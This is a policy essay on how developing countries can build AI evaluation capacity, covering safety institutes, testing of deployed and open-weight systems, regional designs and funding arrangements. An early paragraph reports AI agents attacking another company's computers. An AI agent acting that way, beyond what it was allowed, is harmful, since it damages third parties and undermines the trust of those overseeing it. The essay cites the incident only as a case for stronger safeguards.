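Frontier models can harm people in countries that had no part in building or approving them. Segun and colleagues describe a self-styled youth organisation that used ChatGPT to write comments and articles aimed at influencing Ghana's presidential election. OpenAI noticed and banned the accounts, but Ghana depended on an American company to find and disclose the problem.

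Cyberattacks are the more urgent worry. Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026) reports a speech by Sudeep Shrivastava, chief operating officer of the IndiaAI Mission, the government's AI programme. He cited an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on the computers of Hugging Face, another AI company, as a reason for stronger safeguards. Segun and colleagues argue that such risks could be more severe in Africa because of existing vulnerabilities and scarce resources. For example, a hospital with old software and no security staff would probably take longer to recover from an attack than a large London hospital.

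Supporters also want a say in the rules. In late September 2026, the American and Chinese presidents agreed to set up a channel to communicate about AI safety and incidents. Shrivastava objected to the two countries settling safety rules without India and others. The Hindustan Times column *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) warns that if India waits, others will define AI safety for the developing world. The Business Standard column *Time to evaluate AI's risks to institutions amid growing strategic concerns* (2026) calls frontier AI a systemic operational and geopolitical risk and argues that India should build stronger evaluation. If a government has never tested a model, its diplomats can still object to a proposed safety threshold but will struggle to suggest a better one.

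This is a good argument for having technical staff, but a weaker one for having a frontier laboratory. A $2 million institute would mostly rediscover what the British had already found, and it could not stop a developer from releasing a model. Finding that a model can attack banks would not protect any bank. Testing before release would not have exposed the Ghanaian campaign either, because writing political comments is an ordinary use of a chatbot. OpenAI found the problem by monitoring how people used its chatbot.

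Even one or two specialists could read foreign evaluations critically, rerun the parts that need only a public API, and tell banks and power companies which attacks have become easier. Africa already has computer incident response teams, which help organisations deal with cyberattacks, and these would be a sensible place to put such specialists. Segun and colleagues found no AI safety office in any of the teams.

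### The case for deployed systems

Software already helps decide who gets welfare, which patients a nurse sees first and who can borrow money. If a system makes these decisions badly, people are losing out now, and foreign institutes are unlikely to find out. The government also has far more power to get these systems fixed than it has over a foreign company's model. Kenya can tell its own health authority to change a formula, but it cannot make OpenAI retrain a model.

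Galdon Clavell and Magaard add that AI safety institutes cannot fill this gap, because their mandates cover frontier models but not the monitoring of systems after deployment. That is a little too strong, since the International Network's joint exercises tested safeguards in Kiswahili and a scam involving a Kenyan phone company, which matter to ordinary users. But those exercises examined models and simulated tasks, not live public services.

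Galdon Clavell and Magaard also say the institutes have an average budget of $10 million and a few dozen staff. A government should not plan around that budget figure, because the British, EU and Canadian budgets alone total more than $170 million. The average for the eleven members they count would therefore exceed $15 million even if the others had nothing.

The main difficulty with testing deployed systems is political. An institute that tests the welfare system may embarrass the minister who funds it, a risk it doesn't run when it tests an American chatbot. Kenya's government launched its health insurance model after consultants had warned against it, and it could easily have ignored a warning from its own institute too. Audits of local systems are also hard to reuse in other countries.

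Even so, a national body with a small budget should test deployed systems before frontier models. Other countries will test frontier models whether or not Kenya does, and they may share what they find.

### Open-weight models in local use

A new body can do some of both kinds of work by testing open-weight models that people in the country already use, without needing the developers' permission. Dias considers these models especially valuable for developing countries because local companies can adapt them at lower cost. They are therefore likely to be used in local services.

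Suppose a company has adapted an open-weight model to answer farmers' questions in Kiswahili. The evaluators put the same questions first to the original model, then to the adapted version, and finally to the complete service, with its instructions and filters. If the original refuses to recommend a banned pesticide and the adapted version recommends it, the adaptation caused the fault. If both refuse but the service recommends it, the evaluators should look at the instructions or the documents the service uses.

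Evaluators can run the original on their own, but they need the company's cooperation for the other two steps. A ministry that pays for the service can require that cooperation in the contract. The adapted version deserves particular attention because Dias warns that further training can introduce harmful data and that changing a model's parameters can make it fail in new ways. A safety score for the original is therefore weak evidence that an altered version is safe.

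The same work trains staff for harder tests. They learn to run a model, check an automated scorer against human judgments and examine the model's internal activity. If they later get access to a closed model, they will know what to ask for.

However, an institute that tested only open-weight models would miss ChatGPT, one of the AI systems that Indians and Brazilians use most. According to Dias, India accounts for 16% of visitors to ChatGPT and Brazil for 5.8%, second and third after the United States. The institute can cover part of this gap by testing ChatGPT from outside, as any customer can. Testing only open-weight models would also miss older kinds of software, such as Kenya's insurance model, which is not a language model.

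### Choosing the first system

Dias recommends starting with a national AI risk assessment, which maps how AI could harm people in a country. Technical experts would work on it with historians, economists, journalists and the communities affected. The results would differ greatly between regions. Dias names AI-assisted fraud as one of the most prevalent risks in South-East Asia, while Pacific island nations worry particularly about AI's environmental effects and control of indigenous data.

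A full assessment is a lot of work for a team of five. Dias says that mapping the risks, devising the tests and carrying them out can take several months or more. A new body that spends its first year mapping risks will have no test results to justify a second year's budget. It could start with a shorter exercise, asking each ministry which automated systems it uses to decide on benefits, treatment or penalties. It could then rank the systems by how many people they affect, how much harm a mistake would do and whether the evaluators can get the records. Few governments have such a list, so it would be useful even before testing began.

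The body does not have to write its own catalogue of tests. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation publishes one, which Dias describes, covering general abilities, specialised fields such as medicine and law, safety, extreme risks and undesirable uses. A small team could pick the few tests that fit its chosen system and spend its money on local questions.

### Working institutes and announced ones

*Exploring AISIs for the Global South*, by the Centre for Communication Governance at a law university in Delhi, compares the governance, objectives and functions of AI safety institutes in eleven jurisdictions, including Singapore, India, Brazil, Kenya and China. The centre chose them to represent different regions, according to *AI Safety Institutes in the Global South*, a page from KAS, the German foundation that funded the work. The report concludes that countries now setting up institutes may not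 be able to copy the existing ones, because these countries have fewer resources and face different risks, such as low digital literacy. It recommends involving several kinds of organisation in running an institute. The comparison covers "existing and upcoming" institutes together, although the two groups differ greatly.

| Country | Status in late 2026 | Known resources | Evaluation work |
|---|---|---|---|
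| Singapore | Working | Its own testing platform, free to others | Led or co-led all three joint exercises |
| South Korea | Working | Can run models itself | Tested six extra open-weight models in the 2025 agent exercise |
| Kenya | Working | Permanent team and multi-year mandate, but no documented computing power of its own | Kiswahili analysis and ten fraud tasks in joint exercises |
| India | Funds projects, but was not formally constituted in October | About $2 million at first, and a national pool of GPUs shared with AI developers | 13 projects under way |
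| Brazil | Apparently still planned | About $7 million at first | No part in the joint exercises |

Singapore and South Korea have the best records in this group. Both can run a model, find out why a score looks wrong and publish the result. Singapore placed its institute at Nanyang Technological University and South Korea placed its own at a state-funded research institute, so both could draw on researchers already there.

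#### Kenya

Adan and colleagues list three things a standing evaluator needs: its own computing power, a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years. Kenya's institute has the team and the mandate. Segun and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Africa had no dedicated AI safety institute, although Kenya had joined the International Network the year before. They may not have counted Kenya's institute because they were looking for a dedicated research and policy centre.

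The amount of computing power missing is small by the standards of other African programmes. UNDP's *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact* (2026) reports that organisers promised 1.5 million GPU-hours to 130 innovators across the continent. That averages about 11,500 hours each, while Sunbird AI's researchers report that their whole speech recognition study took little more than 100. One average share would let Kenya's institute repeat the International Network's language exercise many times. The programme was for companies working on climate, farming and local-language speech, which suggests that funders had computing power to give and did not think of evaluators.

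Kenya's Cabinet set up a standing committee in June 2026 to steer national AI strategy, according to CIPIT's *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence*. The committee is supposed to promote innovation, jobs and growth, and to put safeguards in place. Those aims can conflict when an evaluator finds a fault in a popular project. An AI bill would sort systems by risk and create an advisory committee that includes the data protection commissioner's office, according to the accounting firm EY (2026). A legal list of high-risk systems would give the institute an obvious place to start testing.

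Kenya is working with Australia, Britain and others on a declaration about AI safety, and wants a particular focus on children (Capital FM, *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative*, 2026). It has also signed a declaration with Anthropic on responsible AI, research and applications, days after Anthropic named Kenya in a report on threats (Whitehead, *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic*, 2026). Such an agreement could help the institute if it includes access to models for testing, but it could also make the institute more cautious about criticising Anthropic.

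#### India and Brazil

India announced its institute in January 2025. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) describes a plan for a central hub whose partner universities and companies would carry out projects. The government received more than 400 proposals in a second round of applications and chose five, on subjects such as detecting deepfakes, auditing for bias and testing the security of generative AI (AI Spectrum India's *India selects five nationwide projects to strengthen safe and trusted AI*).

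By March 2026, a government magazine, New India Samachar (2026), was describing the institute as already at work. In October, however, Shrivastava said that the number of projects would grow after the institute's "formal constitution". Both can be true, because the government can fund projects in the institute's name before the institute legally exists or has its own staff. But unlike an institute, a grant programme has nobody to send to a joint exercise and nobody whose job is to repeat a test after a project ends.

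Policy around the institute is moving slowly too. On 8 October, the IT minister promised a consultation paper on AI within a month. It had not appeared by 6 December, and the ministry cited developments in advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). New models could keep delaying the paper indefinitely.

India's national AI programme offers more than 38,000 GPUs through 14 providers (Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity*). But more than 85% of its computing subsidy has gone towards building Indian generative models, according to Takshashila's *India AI Mission* (2026). The government also cut the programme's total budget for 2025–26 from 20 billion rupees to 8 billion, and gave it 10 billion for the following year. Evaluators therefore have to compete with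 developers for resources from a programme that is smaller than planned.

At the event where Shrivastava spoke, Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark". Many people would count the Indian adaptation of an English-language test for social bias, but Vatsa seems to want tests that Indians designed independently and that developers use.

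Brazil has more money for AI oversight than India but has achieved less with it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that Brazil's national AI plan commits about $4.25 billion through 2028, with less than 0.5% of it, or at most about $21 million, for oversight and governance. Dias names Kenya, India and China, but not Brazil, as developing countries with a safety institute or agency.

#### Newer African bodies

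In November 2025, the University of Cape Town and the Global Center on AI Governance launched a research hub with Canadian and British aid (AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* (2025)). It is one of 13 such laboratories in the same aid programme, according to the news site IT-Online. Eswatini, a kingdom of little more than a million people, has opened a standards centre that is meant to reduce African businesses' dependence on outside assessments, as Omelo reports in *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre*. A new Africa Public Interest AI Council will advise governments on rules, local languages and data ownership, according to Njaaga, in *Who gets a say as Africa races to write AI rules?*

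It is too early to judge any of them as evaluators. Their purposes also differ. A research hub can run tests, a standards centre can tell companies which tests to pass, and an advisory council needs evidence from others.

### Four designs

A government can set up a national institute, pay a network of universities, add a technical unit to an existing regulator, or share an institute with its neighbours. These options differ most in what they let evaluators see.

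| Design | Public services | Private systems, such as credit scoring | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| National institute | If ministries cooperate | If companies cooperate | Public models, plus whatever it can negotiate |
| University network | By invitation, or from public records | By invitation | Public and open-weight models |
| Unit inside a regulator | Can demand records where the law allows | Can demand records from firms it supervises | Public models |
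| Shared regional institute | If the member state opens its systems | If a national regulator helps | Public models, plus whatever members negotiate together |

A national institute is the easiest kind of body for foreign governments to deal with. It can join the International Network, sign agreements with developers and keep the same staff for years. Its weakness is that other ministries at home can refuse to hand over their systems. Unless a law gives the institute a right of access, it may shift towards testing frontier models because nobody can stop it from doing so.

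Universities already have researchers, students and computers, and a professor with a permanent post can criticise a minister more safely than a civil servant can. Chile's GobLab has assessed public systems without being a national institute. But university projects end, and the students who understand the code graduate. India's planned hub is a reasonable solution if it has permanent staff who keep the data and rerun the tests.

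Unlike the other designs, a regulator has the power to demand information. A central bank that supervises lenders can ask how they score applicants, and a data protection office can ask a ministry where its records came from. It is difficult to find people who can analyse the answers. One of the practitioners Dias interviewed said that certification bodies in many developing countries lack the money and staff to take on AI, and small regulators probably have the same problem.

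A small country's regulator will usually do better by questioning the local bank or ministry that uses a model than by making demands of the company that built it. Dias notes that the EU AI Act, which applies to foreign companies, provoked threats of tariffs, and that most developing countries could not withstand such pressure. An American privacy law also forbids companies from giving foreign authorities certain personal communications unless the two governments have an agreement.

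A regional institute lets several countries share the cost of resources such as computing power, test software and cybersecurity specialists. Segun and colleagues want an African AI safety institute, along with an early warning system and an annual safety forum under the African Union. They also mention a proposal for a regional safety task force under an African AI council. Kenya's experience suggests that such an institute should not have one country's staff run every model while the others only translate, because most members would then be no better able to test AI than before. Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant in a joint exercise lead at least one part of it and have direct access to the models. A regional institute could adopt the same rule.

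### Large states and small islands

Countries in the "Global South" need very different national bodies. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, sorts these countries into four types by their capabilities and their priorities for AI governance.

| Type | Examples | Approach to AI governance |
|---|---|---|
| Development-first | Most African Union members | Use AI for development |
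| Rule-balancing | South-East Asia's regional bloc, ASEAN | Adopt outside rules on safety and compliance |
| Sovereignty-shaping | India, Brazil, the UAE, Saudi Arabia | Seek technological and regulatory autonomy |
| External-embedding | Pacific and Caribbean island states | Work mainly through regional and global bodies |

The types are too broad to help a government choose what kind of institute to build. ASEAN includes both Singapore, which led the International Network's tests, and Laos, one of the region's poorest countries. Most African Union members share a type, although only Kenya has an institute in the network. The list of capabilities behind the types is more useful: infrastructure, research, capital, skilled people and institutions able to regulate. A government can check which of these it has before it decides what to build.

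India has enough of all five to combine the designs. Universities could each take responsibility for a few of its 22 official languages, several of which nobody else is likely to test thoroughly. A central institute could keep the test sets, represent India abroad and follow frontier models, while units inside the health, welfare and banking regulators could obtain access to deployed systems. India already has the universities and computers, so its most urgent task is to give the institute a legal basis and permanent staff.

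Fiji or Saint Lucia would waste money on a small copy of that. Their governments use far fewer systems and probably buy most of them from abroad. One trained official in the procurement office or an existing regulator could do a lot by insisting that contracts include a right to have the system tested and a right to change supplier without losing the data. Cai and Guan recommend clauses like the second, as well as rules that countries with little capacity can introduce in stages.

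A shared institute could then do the testing. If ten island states each paid $200,000 a year, they would have $2 million, the same as India's initial allocation. They would save the most where several bought the same product. One technical test of a hospital triage system could serve all ten, and each country would only have to check how the system performed on its own patients. Cai and Guan propose that countries recognise one another's testing tools, which would make it easier to share results.

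Sharing tests through a regional institute would probably work better in the Caribbean, where many governments operate in English, than in the Pacific, where a test in Samoan is of little use in Fiji. Each country would still need its own official, because a regional institute can report that a triage system misses too many sick children but cannot order a hospital to stop using it.

Singapore is also a small island state, and it leads international tests. It can do this because it is rich and has strong universities, so a government should consider its staff and budget before its size.

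## Who pays, and on what terms?

How long funding lasts and who can take it back matter nearly as much as the amount. Evaluators have to repeat their tests whenever a model changes, so they need money every year. A large eighteen-month grant can pay for a good study, but the people who did the work will look for other jobs when it ends.

### National budgets

A government that uses AI to make decisions about its citizens has the best reason to pay for checking it, but oversight gets very little of the money governments set aside for AI. Brazil's AI plan allocates less than 0.5% of its budget to oversight, according to Galdon Clavell and Magaard. That is at most about $4 million a year, and it presumably has to cover work such as drafting rules as well as any testing. India first set aside an even smaller share for trust and safety, $2 million of the $1.25 billion it approved for its AI programme,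 or about 0.16%.

Both countries could afford to spend more. Brazil could double its oversight budget by moving another half of one percent of the plan's budget to oversight, with little effect on data centre construction. In 2025, African governments announced a $60 billion fund for AI infrastructure, talent and companies. If they ever raise that much, a thousandth of it would be $60 million, thirty times India's initial allocation.

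National funding is risky because the government paying the evaluators also runs many of the systems they examine. It can cut their budget after an embarrassing report and give another reason for the cut. A parliament can reduce this risk by approving funding for several years at once, or by placing the evaluators in the national audit office, which already has the job of criticising ministries. Rich states don't always take these steps either, as the American centre's wait for its 2027 funding shows.

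### Credits from developers and cloud companies

AI developers and cloud companies give researchers credits to spend on their services. Adan and colleagues mention Anthropic's credits for safety research, and academic programmes from Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure that African researchers can use. Companies like giving credits because the computing probably costs them less than the list price. Credits are also useful to evaluators, particularly for running a large benchmark on expensive models.

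Credits can be spent only on what the company issuing them sells. A team cannot use them to pay a translator in Kampala or a doctor in Kigali, and in the Rwandan health test the doctors' scoring cost thousands of times as much as a model's answers. $100,000 in credits may be worth very little to a team with no money for wages. The company also decides whether to renew the credits, so the African benchmark teams could not count on running their tests again.

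A company that wanted to help without gaining influence could commit a fixed amount of credit for five years to an independent body, such as a group of universities, which would decide who received it. The company could still see the questions evaluators sent to its models, but it could not respond to a critical result by rejecting the evaluators' next application.

### Foundations

Foundations have promised large sums for AI in the public interest. Galdon Clavell and Magaard list three examples. Current AI launched at the 2025 Paris AI summit with $400 million and aims for $2.5 billion over five years. Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations, has pledged $500 million over five years. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation committed $73.5 million to 144 organisations, an average of about $510,000 each.

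As far as Galdon Clavell and Magaard know, none of the three requires independent evaluation of the deployed systems it supports. They say the grants so far have gone to policy research, advocacy, journalism, AI literacy and community work, which they think raise awareness of the problem but don't check actual systems. That is a little unfair to journalism, given what reporters found about Kenya's health insurance formula. A foundation that wants more evaluation could start by paying reporters and universities to do more such work.

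Much of the newest money is for using AI. In September 2026, the Gates Foundation pledged $1 billion to improve access to AI, according to AsiaOne's *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality as foundation pledges $1.2b* (2026; the headline figure is in Singapore dollars). In May of that year, the foundation and Anthropic announced a $200 million partnership to support health, education and economic mobility programmes in low- and middle-income countries. Only part of the $200 million is grant money, because the total also includes usage credits and technical support.

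Galdon Clavell and Magaard welcome the partnership's aims but worry about its effects. Many new services could come to depend on a model from one company, which also supplies the benchmarks, and nobody knows what the services will pay once the subsidy ends. They suggest two safeguards: independent evaluation of the services, and test sets that work with any company's model. Such test sets would be useful even if the partnership went perfectly, because a clinic with its own test questions can find out within days whether a cheaper model works well enough, and can bargain over the price.

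### Development agencies and banks

Galdon Clavell and Magaard estimate that funders provide $350–600 million a year specifically for AI in development, and that roughly a dozen institutions account for most of it. To their knowledge, none of the dozen makes independent evaluation a binding condition. The World Bank has detailed environmental and social rules for the projects it lends to, but they don't mention AI. A 2023 study by Galdon Clavell found that fewer than a third of the European Union's AI-related research calls referred to trustworthiness, privacy, or ethics and responsibility.

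Development agencies have paid for some of the best evaluations in these regions, including the Robot Laura audit and the thirteen GIZ assessments. But Galdon Clavell and Magaard say that each of their engagements happened because a funder made a one-off decision to pay for it. A partial exception began in 2020, when the Inter-American Development Bank had Eticas screen a group of AI projects seeking funding to expand during the pandemic. The bank later adopted the screening as a standing internal tool, though an internal check before funding doesn't replace an outside test of the finished system.

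The four sources compare as follows.

| Source | What reaches evaluation | How long it lasts | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| National budgets | Under $21 million in Brazil's plan, $2 million at first in India | Usually a year at a time, even within a longer plan | The government or parliament |
| Company credits | Computing and model access, no wages | A fixed period, without automatic renewal | The company |
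| Foundations | Some research and journalism, amount unknown | The length of the grant | The foundation, when the grant ends |
| Development agencies and banks | Occasional audits and assessments | One project | The agency, which may also leave publication to the government |

### The Global Fund on AI

The United Nations has been trying to create a larger source of funding for AI capacity. In September 2024, member states asked the Secretary-General to propose voluntary ways of paying for it and to consider an earlier recommendation for a global fund. He responded in July 2025 with the report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building*. The aim was to help every country reach a "minimum irreducible AI capacity", according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*. The UN's progress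 tracker, *Objective 5.9*, marks this step "Completed", but that refers only to the report.

In February 2026, António Guterres set a target of $3 billion for the fund. He said this was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue, according to a United Nations transcript of his speech in Delhi. Nine months later, a UN News report carried by allAfrica (2026) still described the fund as a proposal. The Bridgetown summit was an obvious occasion for announcing contributions to the fund, but news reports on the summit mention none. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push for it.

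Evaluators might not get much even if the fund reached its target. Guterres said it would pay for skills, data, affordable computing power and "inclusive ecosystems". Testing could fit under the first three, but a ministry choosing between a course for 500 software developers and a team of five evaluators will probably choose the course.

If the fund split $3 billion equally among the 134 developing countries in the main UN negotiating bloc over five years, each country would receive about $4.5 million a year. A tenth of that, about $450,000 a year, would pay for a few evaluation staff and one or two small tests. This would make a real difference in a country that has no evaluators, so the fund's rules ought to list evaluation as a separate purpose. Cai and Guan, who also propose multilateral finance, do list it. They say that real inclusion means enabling developing countries to evaluate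 models and regulate what they buy.

Governments should also find out whether funders kept their earlier promises. The United Nations Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies has published an overview of the money funders announced for AI capacity building between 2020 and 2025. A list of what they then paid, and how much of it went to testing, would be more useful.

### A network for training

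Another UN-backed scheme has made more progress, partly because it needs less new money. Saudi Arabia and Kenya started the Global Network of Centres for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building, which links existing institutions. By February 2026, 14 countries had named centres. Six are in Africa (Kenya, Rwanda, Ethiopia, Senegal, Guinea and South Africa) and five are in Asia (India, China, Vietnam, Kazakhstan and Saudi Arabia). The other three are Brazil, Trinidad and Tobago, and Slovakia. Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the centres had adopted a framework for cooperation and were filling in an "offer sheet" of services they could provide to one another. They also planned to write a guide for countries that don't yet have a centre.

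The network's best-documented results come from a Saudi programme that teaches women about AI. The course takes 26 hours over five or six weeks, and students then take the exam for an introductory Microsoft certificate. In its first year, 29,000 women registered and 6,000 from 86 countries finished. The organisers report a completion rate of 89%, which must refer to the women who started the course, since 6,000 is about a fifth of those who registered. Kenya has used a version of the programme to train more than 300 women in its foreign ministry.

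A diplomat who has taken this course will be better prepared for a negotiation about AI, but no one can learn to evaluate a model in 26 hours. The network could teach evaluation with what it already has. India offers officials from other countries around 10,000 fully funded training places a year, some of them on AI courses. It could reserve twenty places for people who already know programming and statistics, and have them spend six months repeating a published evaluation. A centre in Rwanda could put local-language test design on its offer sheet, and one in Brazil could offer experience with hospital data.

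The arrangement has a financial weakness. If each centre relies on its own government or university, a centre in a poor country may have little to offer and no money to send staff to a centre that offers more. Any member can also stop offering a service when its budget falls.

### The Bridgetown summit

The Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which Barbados and the UN hosted on 23 November 2026, was the latest attempt to attract money. The organisers expected about 150 participants, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported in *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026) that more than 250 came, including people from AI companies and safety institutes.

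The summit's Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Xinhua's summary includes no amounts or deadlines, and no share of the investment set aside for evaluation. The organisers had not planned a negotiated outcome, so nobody can hold a particular government to the Call.

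Guterres also asked states to develop a common framework for managing AI risks within a year. It would include common approaches to testing, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support so that every country could put these into practice. His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation, and that countries could use it to build their own safety arrangements. Small states would need the support to carry out the tests. If states agree on the tests but not on who pays for them, only the countries that can already test will be able to follow the framework.

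Participants proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies give countries a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of GPUs. Reserving even a small share of such a pool for evaluation could help evaluators a great deal. A hundred GPUs running all year provide 876,000 GPU-hours, and 1% of that is 8,760 hours, enough for more than 70 studies the size of Sunbird AI's work on speech recognition.

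The rules of a shared computing pool would have to reserve time for evaluators from the start. Companies training models can use all the computing power they are given, and an evaluator who joins the queue after a new model comes out may wait until the results no longer matter. The rules should also stop the host country from deciding alone who gets time. The pool can run only models whose weights evaluators can obtain, so evaluators would still need cash or credits to test most of the leading closed models.

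Computing power also doesn't help a country that has nobody to act on a warning. Gill cited World Bank figures showing 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. If a regional evaluator discovered that a model makes attacks on hospitals easier, it would struggle to find a team to warn in most of the poorest countries.

### American and Chinese offers

The United States and China both want other countries to use their AI, and both offer help. In July 2025, an American executive order set up a programme to promote exports of complete AI packages. Each package includes chips, data storage, cloud services, data systems, models and applications, and the government can support sales with loans and guarantees. The order requires sellers to include measures for the security of their models, but it does not require them to give buyers the means to test whether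 the system works on the buyer's own population.

In its AI capacity-building plan of September 2024, China offered developing countries training and cooperation on infrastructure, and supported common international frameworks for assessing AI's security risks. Cai and Guan add that China promotes cooperation through the Digital Silk Road, its programme of digital projects abroad, and through open-source models. Buyers can inspect an open-source model only if they have the people and computers to do so, and a service built on one may include other software that the supplier keeps secret.

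Neither offer appears to pay for evaluators in the countries that receive the systems. A seller gains little by paying someone to look for faults in its product. But a government with two competing offers has some leverage. It can tell both suppliers that it will sign only if the contract lets an evaluator of its choice test the system before launch and after every major update. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, suggested something similar at Bridgetown when she said that a buyer's ability to cut off an AI system in an emergency "has to be a condition of the sale". A right to test would help the buyer know when to cut the system off.

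A buyer's leverage is weaker when the system is a gift or comes with a cheap loan, and the government of a small country may fear that the supplier will leave. Joint purchasing would help, because a supplier would find it harder to give up ten Caribbean governments as customers than one.

The rivalry also makes shared funding through the UN less likely. At the Security Council in September 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios spoke against letting talks between countries "drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). A government with that view might still pay to train evaluators in friendly countries, but it is unlikely to put much money into a fund the UN controls.

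### Making evaluation a condition of the money

Galdon Clavell and Magaard think funders could act faster than regulators by adding five clauses to their grants and loans. Recipients would have to get an independent evaluation, more thorough for systems with more power over people, and the project's budget would cover it. The evaluators would examine how the systems affect people, with help from local experts and communities. Funders would add AI risk to the checks they already make on applicants and projects. The contract would guarantee, before anyone knew the findings, that they would be published. Funders would also support test sets and tools that work with any supplier's models.

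Suppose a development bank lends a ministry $10 million for software that ranks welfare claims and sets aside $300,000 (3%) of the loan for evaluation. One team could test the software on old claims before launch, check after six months whether eligible families were losing benefits, and repeat the check a year later. The bank would pay the team directly so the ministry could not withhold the fee. The ministry would receive the last part of the loan once it had published the findings and its response to them. It would get this money even if the findings were bad, because otherwise everyone involved would have a reason to want a lenient evaluator.

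The best precedent is the Equator Principles of 2003, under which banks require borrowers to assess the environmental and social effects of large projects. Galdon Clavell and Magaard credit the principles with helping to build a new profession in developing countries. They also point out that more than 80% of researchers followed rules on making their work public once funders tied grant payments to compliance.

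Another of their precedents is weaker. They cite a 2015 study by Kaplan and Irvin in which the share of large, publicly funded heart trials reporting a benefit fell from 57% to 8%, and they attribute the drop to mandatory registration. But the study covered only 55 trials and compared those published before and after 2000, five years before medical journals made registration compulsory. Registration may well have discouraged researchers from choosing whichever result looked best. The study cannot separate that effect from other changes in how people ran trials.

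People who hold the control view have a strong objection to the whole proposal. If a bank in Washington requires the evaluation, approves the evaluator and defines harm, it has design authority over how an African ministry examines its own services. The ministry may hire a European firm because the bank already knows that firm. Galdon Clavell and Magaard recognise the danger and say that conditions must not bring back "Northern terms under a new name".

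That is a good principle, but somebody still has to choose the evaluator. Letting the bank choose gives it power over the country, while letting the ministry choose means it picks its own examiner. The best candidate is a third party inside the country, such as the national audit office, a data protection regulator or a university. It could set the questions and hire the team, and the bank would require only that the evaluation take place and be made public. A foreign firm could take part if it trained a local partner to lead the next evaluation.

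Funders can also suppress an evaluation that makes them look bad. In the child-welfare case, the institution that had paid for the system also prompted the audit, and nobody published the report. The publication clause therefore has to bind the funder too.

Conditions would leave large gaps, because they don't cover software that a government buys with its own money or the chatbots people use at home. Small projects need lighter rules, since a $60,000 pilot doesn't justify a $50,000 audit. A ministry that dislikes the conditions could also turn to a funder or foreign supplier that asks for less. If a dozen institutions do provide most of the money, they could make this easier to manage by agreeing on the same clauses.

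### Forty years of health surveys

Conditions on individual projects produce separate evaluations, but some questions require repeating the same measurement for decades. Galdon Clavell and Magaard give the example of the Demographic and Health Surveys, which the American aid agency USAID began funding in 1984. Interviewers visit households and ask about subjects such as births, child deaths and vaccinations. The surveys have covered about ninety countries with largely standard questions, so a health minister can compare Ghana with Nepal, or with Ghana ten years earlier.

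Nothing like this exists for AI. A similar survey could ask households every two years whether software had helped decide their benefits, loans or medical care, whether anyone had explained the decision, and whether they had managed to get a mistake corrected. Each country could also keep a private set of test questions in its main languages and run them on whichever models people were using. The results would be far more valuable by the fifth round, because they would show whether things were improving.

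The surveys also show the risk of depending on one government. In February 2025, the US government ended its support for them as part of its cuts to foreign aid. Surveys under way in several countries stopped, though the Gates Foundation later gave temporary funding so that some of the work could continue. National statistical offices had usually done the fieldwork and still had people who knew how to interview households, but much of the money, technical help and data processing had come through one American programme.

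No AI evaluator has been able to rely on a funder for anywhere near forty years, so the precedent is still worth copying, with some changes. Several funders should share the cost, with none paying more than about a third. Participating countries should pay a growing share, and each should keep copies of the data, questions and software so that it could run a smaller version alone.

An endowment would give evaluators the most security. If it could safely pay out 4% a year, a national body with a $2 million budget would need $50 million. The proposed Global Fund's $3 billion would endow sixty such bodies. Donors may object that this ties up 25 years of spending at once, and that no one could close an institute with a guaranteed income if it became lazy.

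A rolling commitment is a reasonable compromise. Funders would promise five years of support and add another year each time one ended, provided the evaluators were still publishing useful work. If a funder lost interest, it would stop adding years, and the evaluators would have about four years to find a replacement. Funders should put the money in a trust from the beginning, because the American cuts of 2025 ended aid contracts before they expired.
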